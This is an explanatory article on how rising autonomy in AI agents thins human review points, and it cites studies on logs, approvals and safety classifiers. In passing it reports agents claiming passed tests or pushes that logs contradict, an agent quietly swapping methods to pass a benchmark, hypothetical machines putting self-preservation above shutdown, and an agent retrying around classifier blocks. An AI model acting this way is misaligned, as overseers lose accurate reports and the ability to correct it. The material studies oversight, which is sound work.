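# How AI autonomy changes what operators can observe, and what active supervision must supply

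## Autonomy levels, faults and symptoms

The autonomy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how much it decides and does before a person has to act or approve. A spell-checker that underlines a word has almost none. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, usually over many steps, can have a great deal. Some agents write and run code for hours while nobody watches the individual steps. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it in use. Operators can correct only the problems they learn about, and they learn about many of them at review points, when the system shows a person its work or needs something from them. A more autonomous system has fewer review points. This is most of its appeal, but it also means a defect can do damage for longer before anyone notices.

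The terms for discussing this topic come from fields that developed mostly separately. Engineers of dependable computers defined what a fault is. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have been drawing up scales of automation since the 1970s. The language of machine pathologies comes partly from psychiatry and partly from science fiction.

### Fault, symptom and failure

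Engineers distinguish between the terms "fault", "error" and "failure", which are more or less interchangeable in everyday English. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is whatever caused the error, or whatever investigators judge to have caused it. A fault stays dormant until it produces an error, and many errors never reach the outside of the system.

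Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It reads the invoices, looks up each supplier's bank account in a file it maintains, and sends the money. The fault is that the file identifies suppliers by name alone. This does no harm for two years, because no two suppliers share a name. Then a second firm called Northgate starts sending invoices. The agent merges the two records and replaces the old account number with the new one. The first Northgate's account number is now wrong in the file, which is the error. The failure happens on the next payment day, when the agent sends the first Northgate's money to the second.

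A symptom is any observable sign of the fault, and it can appear before or after the failure. The overwritten account number is in the agent's log from the moment of the merge, days before any money moves. Later, the unpaid firm may send an angry letter, or the accounts may not balance. The failure can also happen without anyone at the company seeing a symptom, if the second Northgate says nothing and the first is slow to chase payment.

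Strictly speaking, the bad rule is the fault and the corrupted record is the error. An operator who wants to know why a payment went to the wrong firm seldom needs that distinction, so "fault" can mean either the underlying defect or the wrong internal state. Avižienis and colleagues also point out, more importantly for AI, that a service can comply with its specification and still fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Nobody told the payment agent, for example, that two firms might have the same name. An agent that works from a few sentences of instructions in English probably runs into gaps like this often.

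One misdirected payment is a single mistake. If the agent merges the two Northgates again every time a clerk separates them, the fault shows as a persistent pattern of wrong behaviour, which people call a "pathology" in machines.

### What the autonomy scales measure

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) brought the scale's ten levels to a wider audience in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything without help. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves,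 and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes this within a set time.

From level 7 upward the computer acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports to the person afterwards. At level 7 it always reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only if asked, at level 9 only if its program selects the action for reporting, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. In the payment example, a clerk at level 5 sees the payee and account number before the money is sent, while a clerk at level 8 would have to think to ask for them afterwards.

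A single number for autonomy can mislead, though, because a system does several kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The payment agent might gather and analyse invoices with no human help while a person takes every decision to pay. The clerk who approves a payment to Northgate then sees an account number that the agent fetched from a file the agent keeps, so the clerk is checking the decision but not the information behind it.

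The same paper notes that automation changes what people do and does not merely reduce their work; it can, for instance, impose new demands for coordination. Researchers dispute how well the scales predict those changes. In a reply to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the predictions can differ from what people observe in real workplaces. A level of automation describes a system's design, and how people will behave around that system is a separate, empirical question.

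Most readers know autonomy levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for cars, which has since been applied to AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describes an adaptation by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. At level 1, the system carries out a single automated task and the person directly oversees the rest. At level 2, it handles a range of tasks, but the person must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any moment. At level 3, it does most tasks but still relies on the person for critical decisions. At level 4, it does all tasks in certain circumstances, with human oversight outside them, and at level 5 it does all tasks with no oversight. The adapted scale measures how much of the job the system can do alone, so capability and autonomy rise together on it.

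Lassiter and Bent contrast this with scales that grade a role. Morris and colleagues grade the AI's role, which rises from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the user's role, which shrinks from operator to observer. The two scales are easy to confuse because they share some terms. A "consultant" is the AI on Morris's scale and the human on Feng's. Feng's "operator" can also mislead, because it means a user who drives the work personally, at the lowest level of autonomy, whereas in the usual sense of the word a system has an operator at every level.

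Feng and colleagues explain their levels with one example in which only the division of work changes. At every level, the same model has the same tools (a browser, code execution and document writing) and is asked for the same report on what generative AI has done to the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level and user's role | What happens with the request | Control left to the user |
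|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on demand | The agent acts only on invocation or approval |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent share out a plan; the agent reads reports, the user keeps the data analysis | Free editing of the agent's work, and takeover at any time |
| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to pursue and whether its references are reliable | Comments, pauses and requests for changes; possibly no direct takeover |
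| 4, approver | The agent picks sources and data, and stops for a login, an access key or a yes to its report format | Approval or refusal, under conditions that the user can specify beforehand |
| 5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

The observer's row matters most for hidden faults, because an observer can only read the logs and use the off-switch.

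Feng and colleagues use the fixed example to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very able agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Autonomy is also separate from what Feng and colleagues call agency, the range of things an agent is able to do. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but its autonomy is high if it does sums in the background all day without anyone looking. An operator can therefore decide how much autonomy a task warrants separately from how much the model could handle.

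Their proposed test fits this idea imperfectly. In an "assisted evaluation", a tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. This measures the least help the agent needs to succeed, which must depend heavily on how capable it is. A poor agent that a company has left running unattended would score at a low level, even though its operator has only an observer's view of it.

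The scales measure different things, so a level number means little without the name of its scale. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues list two examples at level 5 as of June 2025: Voyager, which plays a video game, and The AI Scientist, which automates research projects. These claims can both be true, because mastering every task is much harder than giving the user no way to step in, which a fairly modest program can do.

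### Atkinson's psychopathology of machines

None of these scales deals with what goes wrong inside the system, which is the subject of *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* (Atkinson, 2015). Psychopathology is the study of mental illness and maladaptive behaviour. Atkinson, who worked at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, describes it in engineering terms, as the study of "fault modes of the human mind", before applying it to machines. He says the paper began as a bit of fun with fictional robots that run amok, chiefly HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

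Atkinson claims that intelligent, autonomous machines have fault modes that other kinds of automation lack. In his account, the purpose of autonomy is to choose what to do next in situations that nobody has fully specified. In practice, the machine can't compare every course of action and take the best, because the options are practically endless, the relevant facts are never all available, the consequences are uncertain, and the computation can require time or memory that grows exponentially. So it uses rules of thumb to allocate its limited computing effort and picks an option that is good enough. Atkinson conjectures (his word) that this struggle for resources is a principal source of the new faults.

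In the worked example, HAL's highest-priority goal is to investigate the monolith at Jupiter, and it also has a default policy of protecting the crew. When the two conflict, HAL relaxes the policy and kills the crew, because it is certain that it can finish the mission without them. Real planning software also has to deal with conflicts between goals. Guaranteeing that a planner will detect every conflict is computationally intractable, so it looks for conflicts where they seem likely and may discover the others only while carrying out the plan.

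Atkinson's list also includes indifference, in which a system drops a goal that a human gave it because the goal ranks too low against others, seems irrelevant, or lies beyond the system's competence. In self-motivated behaviour, a goal the system generated for itself, such as self-preservation in a dangerous setting, outranks a command to shut down. In solipsism, a system puts more confidence in its own inferences than in its observations, which can undermine the constraints people have placed on it. Atkinson stresses that neither indifference nor self-motivated behaviour requires self-awareness, though both can look like signs of it.

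Some of these faults are not obviously new. Atkinson includes the failure to retract a belief after new information has overturned it, but an ordinary database with a stale record has much the same problem. He also includes over-generalisation, which he calls a classic problem in machine learning. The case for novelty looks much stronger for faults of choice. The payment agent might drop one of its goals without reporting it, which a payroll program cannot do because it does not choose among goals. If the agent indefinitely put off a difficult supplier's invoices in favour of easier ones, there would be no crash or error message, and the missing payments would be hard to spot in a log.

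Atkinson's paper offers little on supervision that an operator could apply. It gives no scale of autonomy and reports no experiments. Atkinson calls efforts to constrain autonomous systems from outside "ill-informed", because the strength of the technology is that it acts in ways nobody anticipated. Yet he concedes that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently autonomous system will conform to explicit policies, including ethical rules. He adds that conventional testing methods break down because the system has a near-infinite number of possible states. These limits make it important to notice trouble once the system is running, but Atkinson leaves open how to do that, and how to diagnose and repair the faults. He thinks some everyday faults may be easy to "cure". For the rest, he asks what "fail safe" would mean for such a machine, and how anyone could tell its honest mistakes from lies.

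He was mainly interested in cyber-attacks, in which an adversary deliberately causes one of these faults. He was also writing about the planners and logical reasoners of his day, not language models. The paper is best read as a set of hypotheses about where faults might lie.

### Synthetic pathologies and levels of agency

A decade later, Watson and Hessami (2025), in *Psychopathia Machinalis*, turned the analogy into a catalogue of 32 disorders, laid out like a psychiatric manual. They define a synthetic pathology as "a persistent and maladaptive pattern of deviation from normative or intended operation". The pattern must significantly impair the system's function, reliability or alignment (its agreement with human goals) and go beyond isolated errors or simple bugs. They call the framework analogical and say they are not suggesting that machines are conscious or suffer.

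The catalogue comes with a scale of agency, by which Watson and Hessami mean a system's degree of independent goal-setting, planning and action. They attach kinds of disorder to its five levels:

- Levels 1 and 2 cover basic language models, which are prone mostly to "epistemic" errors such as invented facts.
- At level 3 a system manages tasks under oversight. Cognitive and alignment disorders become plausible here, for example endless reasoning loops, or putting a user's comfort ahead of accuracy.
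- Level 4 systems operate autonomously in many situations. The risk grows of "ontological" disorders, which concern the system's account of itself, and of "memetic" ones, in which harmful patterns spread between systems or build up between a system and a user.
- Level 5 is hypothetical, a machine of general or superhuman intelligence. It would be open to everything above and especially to "revaluation", the reinterpretation or rejection of the values its makers gave it.

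This ladder is a conceptual proposal. Watson and Hessami reviewed the literature, collected public reports of odd AI behaviour and sorted them by theme, and they state that they did not base the framework on any quantitative experiment. They did run a small study of whether different people apply the labels alike, but it did not test whether agency brings on the disorders. To support the ladder, someone would have to count disorders in comparable systems that differ only in autonomy.

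Watson and Hessami's own examples fit their autonomy levels badly. They place "Goal-Genesis Delirium", the invention of unrequested missions, and "Existential Anxiety" at level 4, and illustrate both with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 made up missions such as stealing nuclear codes in the middle of a conversation. A program that replies when a user writes to it would rank near the bottom of most autonomy scales. Watson and Hessami also say that these dysfunctions scale with capability, and their notion of agency does not hold capability fixed in the way Feng's example does. Even if the dysfunctions did correlate with autonomy, it would therefore be unclear whether autonomy or capability was responsible. It seems safer to claim only that the same fault can have worse effects in a system that acts than in one that only talks, which would hold whether or not autonomy creates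 new kinds of fault.

Watson and Hessami say they chose psychiatry for their analogy over alternatives such as the fault trees of systems engineering because it deals with persistent patterns of behaviour that arise from a complex adaptive system, has many terms for them, and aims at treatment. The analogy has some merit, since developers often cannot determine the cause of a language model's behaviour by examining its parts, and have to infer it from outward signs as a doctor does. Finer distinctions than "hallucination", the usual term for a model's fabrications, are also useful. A false statement might come from missing knowledge, bad reasoning or a mistaken account of what the system itself did, and presumably the remedies differ.

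The labels cause problems when they do more than describe. The definition excludes simple bugs, yet the catalogue includes "Cross-Session Context Shunting", whose example is a caching bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations in March 2023. Watson and Hessami's own table lists the cause as an implementation bug, and the psychiatric name doesn't help the engineer who has to fix it. Other entries include a motive in the description. "Covert Capability Concealment" means hiding abilities "due to perceived fear of repercussions", which is a theory of the cause that an investigator ought to reach only at the end of an inquiry.

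A healthy baseline is also less well defined for an AI system than for a medical patient, whom a doctor can compare with many healthy people. An AI system's "normative or intended operation" is whatever its makers and operators meant, and as the two Northgates illustrate, they may not have said it or even thought of it. An operator can check records for persistence and impairment, but someone may have to decide what the system was supposed to do before anyone can judge whether its behaviour is a deviation.

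## How a symptom reaches a person, and what autonomy removes

Before anyone can judge whether a system has strayed from what it was supposed to do, a symptom has to reach them, which takes four steps. Something has to record the symptom, and something has to present the record to a person. The person then has to notice that it is odd and understand what it means in time to act.

When the agent merges the two Northgates, its log records the change of account number. A payment screen shows a clerk the new number. The clerk notices that it differs from last month's and works out before payment day that the agent has confused two suppliers. Any of these steps can fail. The log might keep only the latest number, or the screen might show only the payee's name. The clerk might miss the change on the fortieth payment of the morning, or notice it and assume that Northgate has changed banks.

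The chance that the symptom gets all the way through is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(reaches a person in time) = P(recorded) × P(presented | recorded) × P(noticed | presented) × P(understood in time | noticed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability is conditional on success at the previous step, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. The total probability cannot exceed the probability of the least likely step. If a record has a one in ten chance of appearing in front of anyone, the total cannot exceed one in ten, however alert the person is.

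The formula describes one route, but a symptom may have others. A letter from the unpaid Northgate bypasses the agent and its log, so an operator would have to calculate a separate product for that route. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, contains a similar case. An agent reported a successful fix, but the user saw while using the software that the feature was still broken, and replied with a screenshot. Relying on the agent's report would have misled them.

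### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the payment agent works first under an approver, who sees every payee and account number before a payment goes out, and then under an observer, who gets a weekly summary and can open the log at any time.

| Step | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Presented, given recorded | 0.9 | 0.1 |
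| Noticed, given presented | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Understood in time, given noticed | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| All four | 0.41 | 0.027 |

The recording figure is the same in both columns because the agent and its log are the same. The approver is about fifteen times as likely as the observer to learn of the symptom, mostly because the approver's presentation figure is nine times as high. A perfect log would raise the observer's total only from 0.027 to 0.028. Showing the observer the account numbers as often as the approver sees them would raise it to 0.24.

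A fault that produces several symptoms gives people several chances to notice it. If each symptom has a 0.41 probability of reaching the approver, two independent symptoms would give the approver a better than even chance of learning about the fault. The observer would need 26. But symptoms of the same fault are seldom independent. If the weekly summary leaves out account numbers this week, it will leave them out next week too.

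### Fewer faults, with a larger share unseen

Suppose that each fault has one chance to reach a person, and that the approver's system has 100 faults while the observer's, which is better built, has only 40. About 41 of the 100 reach the clerk in time, but only about one of the 40 reaches the observer. The more autonomous system therefore has fewer unseen faults, 39 against 59, even though a larger share of its faults go unseen (97% against 59%).

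If a system has N faults and each has a chance p of coming to light, on average N × (1 − p) stay unseen. With the probabilities above, the observer's autonomous system leaves fewer faults unseen if it has fewer than about 61 for every 100 in the approver's system. That threshold depends heavily on how good the approver is. If the approver caught 90% of faults, the autonomous system would need to have about a tenth as many, but if the approver caught none, it would leave fewer unseen even with an equal number.

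Removing the approver doesn't in itself reduce the number of faults. With the same agent and the same 100 faults, about 97 would go unseen under the observer. A better model might have fewer faults. People may also add errors, and Feng and colleagues suggest that a user's intervention could make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

An operator who compares the two systems by their known faults will be badly misled. The approver's system has 41 known faults and the observer's has one, so the observer's looks about forty times as reliable, but the approver's system actually has only two and a half times as many faults. A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability when faults are less likely to be noticed.

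Counting faults also treats them all as equally bad. In the example, the 39 unseen faults do more total harm than the 59 if each is on average about one and a half times as damaging. That could easily happen, because a fault that nobody interrupts can repeat for longer and because an approver checks the agent's most consequential actions before they happen. A clerk who sees a misdirected payment on the screen can stop it in a few minutes, but if the payment goes out every month for a year, the company may never recover all the money.

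However, faults do not have to become more severe as autonomy rises. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a conceptual paper about agents in regulated settings such as public administration, treats reversibility as a property of the action, separate from whether a person has to approve it. Reversibility depends on what the tool does and how hard that is to undo. One of the paper's examples is a highly autonomous agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. The agent can't change any official record, so a hidden fault might cause it to miss a statute but could not cause it to file a contract wrongly. The argument for accepting a larger hidden share is much stronger for this kind of agent than for one that makes payments.

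### Review points lost at each level

People are shown fewer symptoms because autonomy removes review points. The five user roles in Feng and colleagues' scale show which review points disappear. Their running example, a report on the American economy, helps illustrate the losses because some of the sources are behind a paywall or a login.

An operator in this sense is present at every action, so they open the article, see the paywall and decide what to do about it.

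A user acting as a collaborator is no longer present in that way for the agent's share of the work. The agent still tells the user about an article it can't open, and the user decides whether the article matters. Both can also see their progress, so the user can spot an endless search or an invented reference and take over.

When the user becomes a consultant, they no longer do any of the work themselves, so they miss the errors that people find by handling the material. Someone who analyses a dataset personally, for example, will probably notice if years are missing. A consultant can still see the plan, the document as it grows and the agent's questions.

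An approver no longer gets those questions. The agent displays its plan without waiting for comments, and unless a password would help, it skips articles it cannot open. It still stops in a few cases, including before consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues note that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential.

An observer loses even these stops. When the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or changes its method to avoid it. The agent would have asked a collaborator about a gap in the sources, but an observer sees the gap only by reading the log. The observer has to initiate every remaining review.

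Some pauses at the middle levels are more useful than others for finding hidden faults. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops the work at a fixed step regardless of the agent's confidence, from an escalation, where the agent decides that it has reached its limit and asks for help. Escalation avoids many interruptions and works well when the agent is unsure. But the payment agent has no reason to escalate the Northgate payment, because its file has one supplier of that name and a valid account number. A checkpoint on every changed account number would show the error to a clerk.

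People also create review points before the work begins. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) configured agents in advance to prevent particular mistakes and revised plans with them before any code ran. An operator can keep these review points at any level of autonomy. They work best against mistakes that somebody has anticipated, and the company in the Northgate example had not anticipated the one that occurred.

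Products on the market show much the same losses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information to document 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, and placed them on the five-level scale. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they finish a set of actions and then wait for the next message. The five agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5, and two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no way to be involved once a task had started. On business platforms, a person sets up the agent step by step, at level 1 or 2. An incoming email or a database change then triggers the agent, which often runs at levels 3 to 5 with nobody present.

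Ten of the 30 agents in the index gave users detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without the detailed tool record. Twenty had a documented way for users to pause or stop them. Four agents that run autonomously, including Alibaba's MobileAgent and IBM's watsonx, had no documented way to do so. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some may have undocumented controls.

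### Full logs and short reports

Handing work to an agent may improve the first of the four steps, the recording of symptoms, even as presentation collapses. A clerk who pays suppliers by hand leaves the payments and perhaps a few notes, but no record of which column the clerk glanced at before typing the number. A software agent can leave a timestamped entry for every file it reads and every command it runs.

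Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) give some indication of the size of the gap in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They analysed 5,851 of the *SWE-chat* sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command). The software around the agent logs these calls automatically, but the developer typically reads the agent's final message instead of the log. When they matched the claims in each final message to the log entries, they found that a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

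They also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of action the agent had taken. The model scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports left out nearly as large a share of actions in sessions that went well as in those where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. A developer therefore can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign.

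The one-in-eleven figure is close to the 0.1 for presentation in the worked example, but it measures something else. Most of the 59 actions are routine, and a good summary should leave them out. Supervisors need to know what share of symptoms the report omits, which the study did not count. The individual cases are more worrying than the average. One report stated that all tests passed, but the log showed text searches through the test files and no test run. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. Both cases are close to masking, where a system's own corrections or reports keep a symptom from showing.

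A person who is shown the log still has to work hard to read it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate to agents, points out that a raw trace lists events in order without relating them to what the user asked for, so the user has to reconstruct the context and find the failure. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents also produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. An approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the plan, the agent's current state and everything it has already done. Mitchell and colleagues say current interfaces are not designed to support that load on memory.

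A person can miss a symptom even when the display presents the information needed to notice it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. With the standard display of steps and summaries, people missed small but important errors. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

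*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes that loss in more detail. In a controlled experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Others had the evidence but misread it, like the clerk who decides that Northgate must have changed banks. The first group would need better tests, while the second would need help interpreting the results.

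### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

These experiments are small and their tasks are artificial. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can observe how people supervise agents on real work. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two sources. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' software uses to access the models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one call to the next, so it had to analyse each action in isolation. The second was Claude Code, its coding agent, where it can follow whole sessions. Claude classified the material because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

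Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

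The rise showed no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. The figures suggest that most users return to a review point within a minute and that long unattended runs are rare.

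By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that experienced users give up checking actions beforehand and partly replace those checks with interruptions. But Anthropic also says that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Not every interruption responds to a fault, either. In 32% of interruptions,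 people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The most important limitation is that the study doesn't count the faults users missed, so nobody can tell whether interrupting 9% of turns is vigilant or careless.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These stops are escalations in Safin and Balta's sense, so they depend on the model recognising its own uncertainty. Anthropic considers them an important form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

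On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security holes. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Either way, human involvement was lower on work where a fault is presumably harder to see. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Anthropic's manual check found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it identified no involvement.

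The average stakes appear to have been low. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, though that is about 8,000 calls in the sample. More autonomous systems may also have fewer faults. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude again judged success, so a task with an unnoticed defect could have counted as a success.

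The study is also limited to a single provider, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to workflows with many steps. Customers may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably security tests. The study is much better evidence of how often people intervene than of how well they supervise.

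### Later data from the same company

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, on what to do, but only 20% of the execution decisions, on how to do it. The rule that matches suppliers by name is an execution decision, so faults like it would occur where people decide least. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Novices got about five actions and 600 words of output per prompt, while experts got twelve actions and 3,200 words. The people best able to recognise a fault therefore have the most to check at each review point. The analysis excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which probably has the fewest review points.

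Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, but people do seem to examine a plan more closely than one command in a long series. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off entirely.

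Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Every tester had the command on the screen, so the refusal rate roughly measures the last two steps of the path combined. The worked example used 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, for those steps. With 0.136 instead, the approver's total falls from 0.41 to about 0.12, and 88 of the 100 faults go unseen. The observer's system would then have fewer unseen faults as long as it had no more than about 90 faults in total. The testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and they may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that the result supports.

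Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier automatically checks each tool call, replacing the permission prompts. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences in the people or their tasks could account for some of the gap.

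If the gap is real, auto mode reduces harm, but it may not help the operator learn about faults. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent could therefore attempt something dangerous several times, be blocked each time and still finish the job, while the evidence of a fault stays in a log that nobody has a reason to open.

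## How autonomous systems hide their own faults

A system can hide the symptoms of its faults without any deceit. Operators want systems that keep working when something goes wrong, and a system that does this well can run with a fault for a long time before anyone sees a sign of it.

### Corrections that use up the margin

The simplest case involves no AI. An actuator is a device that turns a control signal into motion or force, such as a motor that opens a valve. A controller measures the result and, if it falls short, raises the command until the result is right again. Suppose an actuator normally runs at 60% of its full command, and wear then removes a fraction L of its effectiveness. To keep the output steady, the controller needs

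command = 0.6 / (1 − L)

When L reaches 0.4, the command is 0.6 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.0, and the controller has nothing left to add.

| Effectiveness lost | Command | Output, as a share of what is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 67% | 100% |
| 20% | 75% | 100% |
| 30% | 86% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 83% |

Someone who watches only the output sees no fault until the actuator has lost 40% of its effectiveness. If wear takes one percentage point a week, that is 40 weeks. In week 41 the output starts to fall, and the controller has no reserve left to correct it or to deal with any other disturbance. A larger reserve would hide a larger loss, so an actuator that normally ran at 30% could lose 70% of its effectiveness before the output changed.

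The command climbs from 60% to 100%, so the fault is visible there all along. The correction has moved the symptom from a signal people watch to one they usually don't.

China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board, nearly crashed in this way on 19 February 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the flight from its data recorder in the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three and then went out. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it countered with the control surfaces on the wings, which turned the pilots' control wheel to the left.

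At 10:12:30 the wheel stood at about 7°. Within 40 seconds it had reached about 20°, and at 10:13:43 it reached 22.9°, the most the autopilot could apply. The wings had stayed almost level until then, but now the aircraft began to roll slowly to the right. It was banking at 23° by 10:14:33 and at 64° by 10:14:50, when the captain disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. Two people suffered serious injuries.

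The crew knew about the engine but not how close the autopilot was to its limit. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign that control was getting worse was the wheel's growing deflection. The captain was not holding the wheel, and it was not among the instruments he regularly scanned. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

But masking explains only part of the accident. After the autopilot reached the limit of its control authority, the attitude indicator showed the aircraft banking to the right for most of a minute while the captain concentrated on his airspeed. The NTSB named his preoccupation and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. He had been trained to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot when an engine failed, which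 would have let him feel the growing force himself.

### Workarounds that produce acceptable results

A software agent can hide a growing fault in much the same way by retrying. Suppose the payment agent's connection to the bank sometimes fails, and the agent tries each payment up to three times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, only one payment in a thousand fails altogether. If the failure rate climbs to 50%, seven payments in eight still go through. The average number of attempts per payment rises from 1.11 to 1.75, but a list of completed payments doesn't show this increase.

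A retry repeats the method the operator expected, but an agent can also substitute another method, and the result may look just as good. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society on supervising agents, Passi and Singh describe a case from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare, from video, how fast fruit flies moved when a small light near them was on and when it was off. The laboratory's accepted method is to calculate the averages for each fly and then average across the flies.

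The agent instead used one fly with a lot of labelled data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

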